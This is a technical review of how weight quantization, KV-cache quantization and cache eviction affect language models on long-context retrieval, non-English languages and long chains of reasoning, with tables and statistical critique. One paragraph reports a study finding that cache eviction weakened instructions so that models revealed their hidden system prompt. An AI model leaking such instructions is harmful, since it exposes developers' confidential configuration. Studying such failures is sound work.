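In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) ran these three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7, 32 and 72 billion). They compared each 16-bit model with five quantized versions. FP8 rounds weights and activations to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The other four round only the weights: GPTQ at 8 bits, GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, and NF4, the 4-bit format of the bitsandbytes library. NF4 matters in practice because bitsandbytes is popular, easy to use, and quantizes a model's 16-bit weights as it loads them.

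On RULER, every version answered 300 questions at each of three lengths, and the researchers fitted a regression to all 27,000 answers. Converting the regression coefficients into percentages gives these accuracies for a typical model and question type.

| Version | 8K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 99.6 | 77.9 | 60.2 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2 | 77.7 | 58.6 |
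| FP8 | 98.4 | 76.9 | 54.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3 | 71.5 | 45.9 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 99.2 | 63.6 | 32.4 |

At 8K tokens, no quantized version scores more than about a point below the original. At 128K, AWQ loses 8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 14 and NF4 28. These are fitted values, which differ a little from simple averages over the five models. The largest average drop the paper reports at 128K is 23 points. All three 4-bit losses at 128K are statistically significant, while neither 8-bit version differs significantly from the original at 64K or 128K.

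At 8K, FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ raised the error rate from about 0.4% to 1.7%. This fourfold increase is significant, but it is hard to see in the accuracies because the original model was almost perfect. At 128K, the original model already fails on 40% of the questions and probably answers many of the others correctly by a small margin. The losses may therefore look larger on long inputs partly because the questions are harder. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since NF4 did the most damage on the easiest of the three question types.

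Losses also varied greatly between models. With NF4, Llama 8B lost 30.7 points of accuracy on RULER texts of 64K and 128K tokens, Qwen 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen 32B lost 15.7. On ONERULER texts of the same lengths, Llama 70B lost 59 points (66 according to an appendix), while Qwen 72B gained 0.6. Mekala and colleagues conclude that Llama tolerates quantization less well than Qwen and that larger models generally tolerate it better. The ONERULER results for the two largest models support the first conclusion, but the Llama 70B result contradicts the second. The difference between the families also looks less clear on RULER, where both Qwen models lost substantial accuracy.

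A result on one retrieval test may not carry over to another, even for the same model. NF4 was the worst format for Llama 8B on RULER and the best on ONERULER. Half of the ONERULER questions have no correct needle, so a model that starts answering "none" more often scores higher on those and lower on the rest. That might explain the result for Llama 8B, but it can't fully explain the collapse of Llama 70B, because a model that always answered "none", or never did, would lose at most 50 points.

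It is hard to tell from NoCha whether quantization harms reasoning over books, because the original models scored about 30%, close to the guessing rate. No quantized format differed significantly from 16 bits. Some models had large drops on books above 75K tokens, including 14 points for Qwen 72B with 4-bit GPTQ and 13 for Llama 70B with 8-bit GPTQ. But Llama 70B had no comparable loss on the retrieval tests with the same 8-bit weights.

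According to Mekala and colleagues, accuracy losses from quantization can be up to five times as large in other languages as in English. On the longer ONERULER texts, the 4-bit formats lowered accuracy in English by 2.1 to 4.6 points. NF4, one of these formats, lowered it by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 points in low-resource languages (those with fewer than 250,000 Wikipedia articles). At 8 bits, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points in any group. The ratio is imprecise because only one in 26 questions is in English. It may also depend heavily on one model, since a 59-point loss in Llama 70B adds about 12 points to an average over five models.

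### Why length could matter

Before it writes a token, a model compares a query vector q with a key k_i stored for every earlier token i. It then mixes the stored values v_i in proportion to how well their keys match. Leaving out a constant, the calculation is

a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j), output = Σ_i a_i v_i.

The shares a_i add up to 1, so each token in the haystack takes a little attention away from the needle. Suppose the needle's key has a score q · k of 12 and every other token has a score of 0. The needle receives 95% of the attention among 8,000 other tokens, but only 56% among 128,000. If rounding lowers the needle's score from 12 to 11, its share falls by 7 percentage points, to 88%, in the shorter text and by 24 points, to 32%, in the longer one.

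Rounding also changes the scores of the other tokens, and a longer text has more tokens that could outscore the needle by chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 8,000 is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 128,000 about 4.5. This modest increase would matter mainly for false needles whose scores are already close to the right one's. The explanation therefore fits tests with many similar keys better than tests with a single needle.

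Mekala and colleagues suggest that errors in how the model represents position are another cause. Llama and Qwen rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. A technique called YaRN rescales these angles so that a model can read texts longer than those it was trained on. *Q-ROAR* (2025) found that rounding the weights of Llama 2 7B did only modest damage at the original length of 4K tokens but caused clear losses once YaRN had extended the range to 32K or 64K. Extending the range doesn't always cause such losses in a quantized model, though. Mekala and colleagues also used YaRN for Qwen above 32K tokens, and the two larger Qwen models still did well on ONERULER at 4 bits.

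The keys and values can also be inaccurate. Weight quantization leaves the KV cache at 16 bits, but the model computes the cache's entries with rounded weights, so they contain errors. Quantizing the cache as well adds more rounding error.

There is little direct evidence about which of these mechanisms matters most. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) examined attention heads, the units within each layer that compute attention separately. It measured how well 4-bit weights preserved the set of heads that attend most strongly to the first token of a text. As texts lengthened from 512 to 4,096 tokens, agreement with the original version fell from 0.744 to 0.619 in one small model but rose in two others. Length therefore had no consistent effect across these models, but the texts were far shorter than those on which 4-bit models lost the most performance.

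### Quantizing the KV cache

For long inputs, the cache can take more memory than the weights. *Compactor* (2025) reports a 26 GB cache for a 100,000-token prompt on the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. At 4 bits, that model's weights would take about 16 GB. Someone who has already quantized the weights therefore has a strong reason to compress the cache next.

One popular method, KIVI, rounds keys and values differently. In the keys, a few positions in the vector have large numbers for every token, so KIVI gives each position its own scale. In the values, certain tokens have large numbers throughout, so each token gets its own scale. The most recent tokens stay at full precision. *D-Quant* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested Qwen3-8B on RULER with a KIVI cache of about 2 bits per number.

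| Input length | 16-bit cache | 2-bit KIVI cache | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 94.7 | 84.2 | 89% |
| 8K | 93.7 | 81.1 | 87% |
| 16K | 93.3 | 78.4 | 84% |
| 32K | 91.3 | 69.4 | 76% |
| 64K | 78.8 | 48.3 | 61% |
| 128K | 72.1 | 33.8 | 47% |

Between 4K and 32K tokens, the model loses about 3 points with an intact cache, while it loses 15 with a 2-bit cache. This is better evidence that quantization does more damage on longer inputs than the results for quantized weights are.

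The number of bits alone doesn't determine the loss. D-Quant uses nearly the same number of bits as KIVI but averaged 86.5 over all six lengths, compared with 65.9 for KIVI and 87.3 for the 16-bit cache. These figures come from D-Quant's developers, so an independent test would be useful. *AnchorKV* reports that another method, TurboQuant, performs close to an uncompressed cache at 3.5 bits.

Rounding the cache can also have a different effect from rounding the weights to the same precision. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024) tested both on texts of up to 16K tokens in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*. Rounding the weights to 3 bits did more harm on texts above 4K tokens than on shorter ones. Most models were even more sensitive to rounding the cache, but this depended on the family. On long texts, LongChat models declined noticeably even with an 8-bit cache, Vicuna models did so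 only at 4 bits, and Mistral models showed no noticeable decline even at 4 bits. To keep losses on long texts below 2%, Li and colleagues recommend 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache.

### Dropping entries from the cache

Other methods delete some cache entries and keep the rest at full precision. SnapKV, for example, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last part of the prompt. This can work very well when that part contains the question and the answer needs only one fact. In *PyramidKV* (2024), a related method kept 128 entries from texts of up to 8K tokens, and Llama 3 70B still found the needle every time. Other deletion methods did much worse with the same number of entries.

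Methods that drop entries from the cache can delete something that a later question needs. Quantization keeps an approximate record of every token, but *QEvict* (2026) points out that most dropping methods can't recover an entry once they have removed it. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) warns that questions that depend on several facts are at particular risk. If each of four necessary facts has an independent 90% chance of remaining in the cache, all four remain only 66% of the time.

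The missing text can also be an instruction. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that, when a prompt contained several instructions, methods that drop cache entries damaged some instructions much more than others. One consequence was that models revealed the system prompt, the developer's hidden standing instructions. Because the problem comes from losing prompt text, testing the model with a full cache would not reveal it.

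The same distinction helps explain a surprising result about reasoning. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of dropping KV cache entries on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Performance on all tasks remained stable while the methods kept more than 40% of the entries. When they kept less than 20%, accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 75% to below 50%, while accuracy on MMLU and common-sense questions fell much less. The paper's first version, *Can LLMs Maintain Fundamental Abilities under KV Cache Compression?* (2025), reports drops in arithmetic performance of 17.4% to 43.3%, depending on the method, and of 9.67% to 25.53% for a model distilled from R1.

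Dropping cache entries leaves the weights untouched, so the fall in arithmetic accuracy doesn't mean that the models lost their mathematical ability. The prompts included worked examples, which help far more with arithmetic than with MMLU. When the methods kept 10% of entries instead of 30%, arithmetic accuracy fell from 50% to 5% with one example in the prompt, but only from 75% to 50% with eight. Keeping a tenth of a short prompt leaves few entries, so the single example may no longer be usable. Liu and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a method that keeps or drops each example as a whole.

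### Evidence that little is lost

Red Hat, which distributes quantized models, reached a more favourable conclusion in *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?* It tested 8-bit floating-point, 8-bit integer and 4-bit integer versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on RULER at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. On average, the quantized 8B models retained 99.2% of the original's score and the 70B models retained 98.6%. Most versions retained over 99.5% at every length, but at 128K the 4-bit 8B model retained only 85% and the 4-bit 70B model only 88%.

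Chance is an unlikely explanation for the two losses at 128K, although Red Hat considers the results there too noisy to interpret because even the original models scored below 65. Red Hat ran nearly 200,000 evaluations. If it spread them evenly, each score is based on about 4,000 questions and has a sampling error of less than one point. With an original score of 60, the losses would be about 7 and 9 points. Red Hat's stronger objection is that a model scoring below 65 is a poor choice for such long texts, quantized or not.

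The two evaluations largely agree at 8 bits, and both show a substantial 4-bit loss at 128K. They differ on how large the 4-bit loss is and whether it has already begun at 64K. Red Hat's figures imply that Llama 8B lost at most about 5 points averaged over 64K and 128K, while Mekala and colleagues found a loss of 21.2 points with 4-bit GPTQ. Different weights are unlikely to explain the gap, since Mekala and colleagues took their GPTQ files from the collection Red Hat's group published.

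The choice of questions more likely explains the difference. Mekala and colleagues used only retrieval questions, some of which required an exact 32-character string, so a single wrong character made the answer wrong. Red Hat's average also includes tracing links between variables, counting words and answering ordinary questions. The headline results also differ because Mekala and colleagues included NF4, the most damaging format, and the Qwen models, while Red Hat's overall average weights 4K and 128K texts equally.

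Quantization settings affected accuracy in these tests too. When Mekala and colleagues first applied the standard 8-bit GPTQ recipe to Llama 70B, accuracy fell noticeably. They restored it by adding SmoothQuant, a fix that Kurtić and colleagues had found for the same model.

Results for answering questions from real documents are mixed. In the *D-Quant* tests, the model with a 2-bit KIVI cache kept 90% of its original score on questions about one document and 94% on questions about several, compared with 47% on RULER at 128K. An answer in a real document often has supporting clues nearby, and the usual scoring gives partial credit, whereas a random code must be copied exactly. But the original scores on the two sets of document questions were only 18.7 and 13.1, which left limited room for a decline.

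Quantized weights give less consistent results. In *PagedWeight* (2026), a small mixture-of-experts model with 4-bit weights kept 97% of its original score on summarizing meetings, 90% on finding a passage and 61% on questions about stories. Chance probably affects the ranking of the tasks, because the unquantized model's scores were again low, between 12% and 24%, and the 5-bit version was worse than the 4-bit version at finding passages.

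Agrawal and Mayer (2026) found that, among methods that compress only the cache, 4-bit KIVI gave the most stable quality across two models and several kinds of document task (*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*). Merging similar cache entries greatly improved some question-answering results, but its effect varied widely between tasks. *Compactor* matched the full cache on a set of real-document tasks after dropping half of the entries.

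Average scores can stay stable even when a model fails on particular documents. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) looked for inputs that a model handled well with a full cache but on which compression reduced the score by more than 10%. It found such inputs even for methods with a small average loss, and the weakest areas were question answering and summarization. More accurate compression methods had fewer of these failures but still had some.

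## Languages other than English

Mekala and colleagues tested 4-bit models on long inputs and found that they lost more accuracy in other languages than in English. Other researchers have found such gaps on short inputs too, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the number of bits and the measure.

To answer a science question in Yoruba, a model has to understand Yoruba, know the science, and give its answer in the required form, such as a single letter or a sentence in the right script. Compression could damage any of these. Translation into English mainly tests the first, since the model needs few facts and writes in English. A translated exam tests all three at once, so a lower score doesn't reveal which one failed. (The multilingual score of von Rad and colleagues is even harder to interpret, because half of it comes from a test of social bias.)

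### Larger models at 4 bits

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of the question. The researchers, who work at Cohere, tested four of the company's models, ranging from 8 to 103 billion weights, in up to 23 languages. The tests included a machine-translated MMLU, grade-school maths problems, translation to and from English, and a check that the model replies in the language the user wants.

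With 4-bit weights, the 103-billion-weight model's average score, excluding maths, fell by 0.7% in five Latin-script languages and by 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. These losses are for the crudest 4-bit version, which uses one scale for a whole column of weights. With GPTQ and a separate scale for each smaller group of weights, the losses were 0.4% and 0.7%.

About half of the gap between Latin-script languages and the others in the crude version comes from a single test, in which the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language. Quantization raised that score by 2.9% for Latin-script languages and lowered it by 0.4% for the others. The gap was smaller on MMLU, where scores fell by 3.9% and 4.9%, respectively.

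When users wrote in a language other than English, 99.2% of the model's replies were entirely in that language before quantization and 99.3% after. Translation scores fell by 1.6% in each direction, while MMLU fell by 4.3% and maths by 8.8%. Translation scores use a different scale, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the model had lost knowledge of the languages themselves.

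Marchisio and colleagues concluded that difficult tasks such as maths degrade fastest. Wang and Bagci audited earlier work and found that the gap between maths and other tasks vanished in three of five settings after they corrected for guessing. For example, the correction raises a 4.3% loss on MMLU to 7.0%, close to the 8.8% loss on maths. The smallest model lost a corrected 6.5% on MMLU and 13.8% on a four-option reading test, compared with 7.5% on maths. Maths still degraded much more than MMLU in one 35-billion-parameter model quantized with 4-bit GPTQ, which lost 13.1% on maths and a corrected 3.5% on MMLU. That model lost only 2.2% on the same maths problems in English.

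Marchisio and colleagues say that automatic metrics "severely underestimate" the damage from quantization. Native speakers compared the 103-billion-parameter model's replies to 150 demanding prompts before and after 4-bit GPTQ. The quantized model did 16.0% worse in Japanese and 16.6% worse in French, while its automatic scores fell by 1.7% and 0.3%.

However, the two kinds of percentage measure different things. The human figure is

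(win rate − 50) / 50,

so −16.0% means that raters preferred the quantized model's reply 42% of the time instead of 50%. Replies that were only slightly worse, but consistently so, could produce that result. With 150 prompts, the win rate also has a standard error of about 4 points, so the Japanese result is only two standard errors from no difference. The average over four languages, a loss of 10.5%, is harder to put down to chance. It was almost the same for French and Spanish (10.6%) as for Japanese and Korean (10.3%), so the human ratings don't support the claim that non-Latin scripts suffer more. On an easier set of prompts, the average loss was 4.1%, and Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model.

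### Small models at 3 bits

The gap between languages is much larger in small models at low precision. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized two 3-billion-weight models to 3 bits using GPTQ with English calibration text. The table shows how this affected the perplexity of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Language | Intact | 3-bit | Increase | Increase relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
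| English | 13.71 | 18.56 | 1.35 times | 1 |
| Spanish | 9.45 | 15.15 | 1.60 times | 1.2 |
| Russian | 5.90 | 12.51 | 2.12 times | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 11.26 | 34.21 | 3.04 times | 2.3 |
| Korean | 7.98 | 27.85 | 3.49 times | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 7.99 | 34.91 | 4.37 times | 3.2 |

The measured damage to the two models ranges from 1.2 times the English level for Spanish to 3.2 times for Arabic, though Thomas summarizes it as two to four times larger outside English.

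On a translated MMLU, Qwen lost a larger share of its ability in Japanese and Korean than in English. Its accuracy fell by 21 to 23 points in each language, from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. But in Japanese and Korean it had started closer to the 25% that guessing alone would score. After correction for guessing, the model retained 42% of its ability in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.

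Thomas then tried to repair the quantized models. For each language, he trained a small correction to every layer on 256 passages in that language. The corrections added 0.12% to the number of weights. In Arabic, they lowered Qwen's perplexity from 34.91 to 13.70, closing 79% of the gap to the unquantized model's 7.99. They closed 70% to 83% of the gap for most languages in non-Latin scripts, though only 57% for Russian in Qwen. But averaged over eight languages, they recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17% in Llama 3.2 3B.

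His explanation is that rounding damages Llama's early and middle layers most, and later layers then build on the faulty results. When he corrected only the first half of the layers, perplexity recovered more than when he corrected every layer, but accuracy recovered less, at 9.5%. This is good evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the correction may have removed most of the language-specific damage in Japanese and Korean and left the damage that English shares. With the correction, Qwen scored 36.7% in Japanese and 35.9% in Korean, retaining 43% and 44% of its original lead over guessing, compared with 42% in English without the correction. The perplexity results may also look too good, because the training passages came from the same kind of web text as the test.

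The problem seems to shrink in larger models. At 7 billion weights, the correction recovered only 8.5% of the lost accuracy. Thomas attributes this to the model having less language-specific damage to repair. He also cites Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), who found no extra harm in languages other than English in a 70-billion-weight Llama at moderate precision.

Small models also do better at 8 bits. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions in Bangla. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's MMLU score, which fell from 35.8% to 33.3%, keeping 77% of its original lead over guessing.

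The same study reports that 8-bit quantization cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on common-sense questions from 44.0% to 18.8%. That result is unreliable because the quantized file is named ShiningValiant3 and seems to be a separately modified model. OpenAI had also already trained the supposed full-precision baseline with 4-bit expert weights. The study has no English comparison, and Hossain and colleagues present an effect specific to Bangla only as a hypothesis.

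### Scores below guessing

In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested four small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in eight languages, before and after 4-bit NF4 quantization. The exam questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in both Hindi and Yoruba, which is too low for lost knowledge to explain.

A model that guessed would score 3.6% if only 36% of its answers were valid. Soualhi confirms from the output logs that models were writing something other than an option letter. He describes this as a collapse in the quantized model, but the intact model scored 3.6% in his own results. Quantization lowered the scores to 1.5% in Hindi and 2.4% in Yoruba. The model was therefore already failing to answer in the required format before compression, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it could handle Hindi or Yoruba at either precision.

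Quantization probably broke the output of the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B. Its score fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian and from 16.3% to 5.6% in Yoruba. Both scores dropped from above the guessing rate to below it, so part of the loss must come from a failure to give valid answers. The scores don't show how much knowledge the model retained.

Wang and Bagci tested damaged models by asking the same questions in different formats. When a model failed questions that required it to write the answer twice, it got 69% of them right when asked for just the answer. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options also avoids format failures, because every question gets a valid answer. Thomas scored his models this way, so the fall to 28.1% in Korean reflects a real loss of the ability to pick the right option.

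Soualhi argues that quantization leaves a model's knowledge in other languages intact but disconnects it from the model's reasoning, which is mostly in English. His main evidence is that, after quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B lost 11.65 points on common-sense questions translated into Swahili but only 1 point on questions originally written in Swahili. The percentages imply about 100 questions in each set, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The two sets also contain different questions, and the result needs a larger test.

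Quantization can also make some parts of a script impossible to write. A model's output layer stores a list of numbers w_k for each token k, and computes the token's score as w_k · h, where h is the final running vector. Suppose that rounding turns one token's list into a weighted average of the others:

w_k = Σ λ_i w_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1.

Quantization can turn a token's output vector into an average of other tokens' vectors. The token's score is then the same average of their scores, so it can never be higher than all of them, and a model that always writes the highest-scoring token will never choose it. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that rare tokens are especially vulnerable because their vectors are short and close together. Across the settings tested, Qwen lost 27% of its Korean tokens and 23% of its Thai tokens, but 0.3% of its Latin-script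 tokens.

A model with these losses may still be able to write Korean, either by spelling the same word with smaller tokens or by producing a lost token when it samples at random instead of taking the top choice. Many quantization tools also leave the output layer at 16 bits. But multiple-choice tests would miss lost tokens, since the model only has to choose among a few options.

### Calibration data, training text and tokenizers

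Researchers have tested only one of the usual explanations by itself, the use of English calibration text. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ and changed only the language of the calibration text, keeping its total length fixed. The table shows how much perplexity rose relative to the unquantized model. It includes plain rounding, which uses no calibration text, for comparison.

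| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Sesotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

With English calibration text, GPTQ did more damage than plain rounding in every language in the table except English. The adjustments GPTQ makes to suit English text can evidently harm other languages. Calibrating on a mixture of ten languages removed the extra damage without hurting English. That mixture included every language in the table, so the result may not extend to other languages.

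Matching the calibration text to the target language doesn't always help. When GPTQ was calibrated only on Swahili text, Swahili perplexity was 9.63, worse than the 8.73 obtained with English text. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili sample produced too narrow a range of activations to represent ordinary inputs. AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice of language, but its results are hard to interpret because its average perplexity was lower than the unquantized model's.

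Calibrating with a ten-language mixture instead of English had only small benefits for accuracy. On a multilingual version of MMLU, GPTQ scored 48.9% with English calibration and 50.2% with the mixture, with a standard error of about 1 point for each score. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores differed by no more than 0.1 points.

Calibration also can't explain the whole gap between languages. Plain rounding raised perplexity three times as much in Hausa as in English. NF4 uses no calibration text either, yet the larger Gemma model in Soualhi's tests lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English. (The smaller one lost only 0.7 in Arabic, so even models from one family don't share an order of fragile languages.)

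A shortage of training text is a plausible cause of the rest. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that languages with lower scores before quantization lost more. When a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B translated into English, its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell by 0.3 points from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but by 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. The output was always in English, so trouble writing another script can't be the cause, and the model had probably become worse at understanding Bengali and Malayalam. If answer margins are smaller in languages the model knows less well, this pattern also fits Wang and Bagci's finding that tasks with small margins fail first.

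The direct evidence on the amount of training text is only a correlation. Cohere hasn't released its training data, so Marchisio and colleagues used the amount of text in a public web collection as a substitute. For the crude 4-bit version of the largest model, the amount of text explained 63% of the variation in loss between nine languages. But the three languages with the least text, Korean, Chinese and Arabic, all use non-Latin scripts, so the correlation can't show whether script or the amount of text caused their losses. Japanese and Italian have almost equal amounts of text, and their losses were similar, at 1.4% and 1.2%. This suggests that script matters less than the amount of text, but in the 35-billion-weight model with 4-bit GPTQ, Japanese lost 2.3% and Italian 0.1%.

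Tokenizers might contribute because they often split words in non-Latin scripts into many short pieces. The model must predict each piece, so errors can build up. Soualhi attributes Qwen 3.5 2B's 16-point loss in Russian to this, but the 4B model from the same family gained 1.6 points in Russian after quantization. Splitting Russian words finely is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. None of these studies isolated the effect of the tokenizer or the amount of training text, which would require training otherwise identical models from scratch.

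## Multi-step reasoning

Long reasoning gives a compressed model many chances to make a mistake. Models trained for reasoning write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the final answer, which can run to more than 10,000 tokens. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and never caught a mistake, it would get through ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Real models catch some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the risk, but compounding errors are why people commonly expect compression to hurt reasoning most.

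The expectation is difficult to test because harder problems usually also need more steps and more text, and most reasoning benchmarks change all three at once. Difficulty, number of steps and length can nevertheless vary separately. A question about an obscure treaty can be hard without requiring any steps, adding forty small numbers takes many easy steps, and filling in a long form takes a lot of writing but little thought.

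*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a study from Meta, reports accuracy and output length on five tests. The table shows its results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1. One quantized version has 3-bit AWQ weights, and the other uses FlatQuant with 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache. FlatQuant reshapes weights and activations so that they round more evenly. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs.

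| Test | Tokens written by the intact model | Intact | 3-bit weights | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,900 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| MATH-500 | 3,900 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 83.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,900 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| AIME | 12,700 | 45.6 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16,500 | 37.7 | 26.9 | 12.3 |

Neither the intact model's score nor the length of its answers predicts the loss from quantization on its own. The intact model scores about the same on GSM8K and MATH-500, but its MATH-500 answers are twice as long, and at 4 bits throughout it loses 10 points on MATH-500 and 3 on GSM8K. GPQA-Diamond and AIME have similar intact scores and answer lengths, yet the model loses half its AIME score and nothing on GPQA-Diamond. One likely reason is that GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so slightly wrong working can still lead to the right one, while AIME requires an exact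 number. However, these results come from one model, and GPQA-Diamond is a small test. The Llama student with 8 billion weights lost 8 points on GPQA-Diamond at the same precision.

### Bit width, model size and difficulty

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same five tests on six models distilled from R1 and on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. (This team is not the Liu and colleagues who tested the KV cache.) The next table gives the change in average score, in points. The weight-only versions use AWQ, and the others use FlatQuant.

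| Student of R1 | Intact average | 8-bit throughout | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 71.9 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 8B | 59.7 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 70B | 74.1 | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −3.4 |

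Quantizing weights to 8 bits causes almost no loss, even when the cache and activations are also quantized to 8 bits. Four-bit weights lower scores by 1 to 3.5 points, and the losses become serious below 4 bits. Larger models lose less within each family, but at 3 bits the 70-billion-parameter Llama loses slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Using GPTQ instead of AWQ at 3 bits reduces the loss from 16.6 to 10.7 points in the smallest Qwen but doubles it from 13.4 to 27.0 in the smaller Llama.

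Some apparent losses of reasoning occur because a method fails on a particular model. Quantizing the cache to 4 bits with QuaRot lowered the 32-billion-weight Qwen's score by 0.1 points but lowered the 7-billion-weight Qwen's score from 63.3 to 6.3. Liu and colleagues traced the larger drop to huge values in the biases (constants that some layers add to their outputs) of the smaller model's key and value layers. Another 4-bit cache method, which rounds the keys before adding the bias, lowered the smaller model's score by only 1.7 points.

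A heavily quantized large model still reasons better than a smaller 16-bit model that uses the same amount of memory. At 3 bits, both 32-billion-parameter models take up about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen at 16 bits, but they score about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

Within mathematics, quantized models lose more on harder tests. At 4 bits throughout, the 7-billion-weight Qwen keeps 99% of its GSM8K score, 88% of its MATH-500 score and 56% of its AIME score. All three tests require written answers rather than multiple choice, so answer format doesn't explain the difference. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-weight Qwen, also at 4 bits throughout, does about as well as the intact model overall but loses more than 2 points on the hardest of the five difficulty levels. However, intact models also write more on harder levels, so even this comparison doesn't separate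 the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning on the same problems, either by cutting the chain of thought short or by inserting the word "wait" to make the model continue. Longer reasoning generally raised the quantized models' scores, but by less than it raised the intact model's, and very long reasoning lowered the quantized models' scores. They suggest that rounding errors build up as the text gets longer. This is a reasonable guess, but the curves would look much the same if the quantized models had lost the ability to solve the problems they still got wrong, at any length.

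### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Rounding may also hurt a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, more than one that learned by copying a teacher. Liu and colleagues base this on one pair of models, QwQ-32B and the R1 student of the same size. The table shows the average loss in points for every low-precision setting they tried on both.

| Setting | R1 student, 32B | QwQ-32B |
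|---|---|---|
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 3-bit cache, QuaRot | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 3-bit cache, simplified KVQuant | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 4-bit throughout, FlatQuant | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 4-bit throughout, QuaRot | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 4-bit throughout, MXFP4 | 12.2 | 16.7 |

QwQ lost more in five of the seven settings and less in the other two, one of which uses the best method for rounding everything to 4 bits. Much of each average depends on 120 AIME problems, where a single score has a standard error of about 4 points, so some reversals are expected.

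The Meta study gives the effect some independent support. QwQ lost 6.4 points with 3-bit GPTQ and 6.1 with 3-bit AWQ, while the 14-billion-weight R1 student lost only 5.2 and 4.0, although a smaller model would normally lose more. The GPTQ reversal in the table may therefore well be luck. The effect is plausible but unproven, since QwQ and the R1 students differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues speculate that copying a strong teacher produces more stable internal representations, but they did not measure this.

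### Longer chains of thought

Quantized models sometimes fail by writing too much. In both studies, mild quantization left the length of the chain of thought nearly unchanged, while 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout tended to lengthen it, especially in small models. In the Meta tests, 3-bit AWQ lowered the smallest Qwen's MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised its average length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, larger drops in accuracy tended to come with larger increases in length (rank correlation −0.73).

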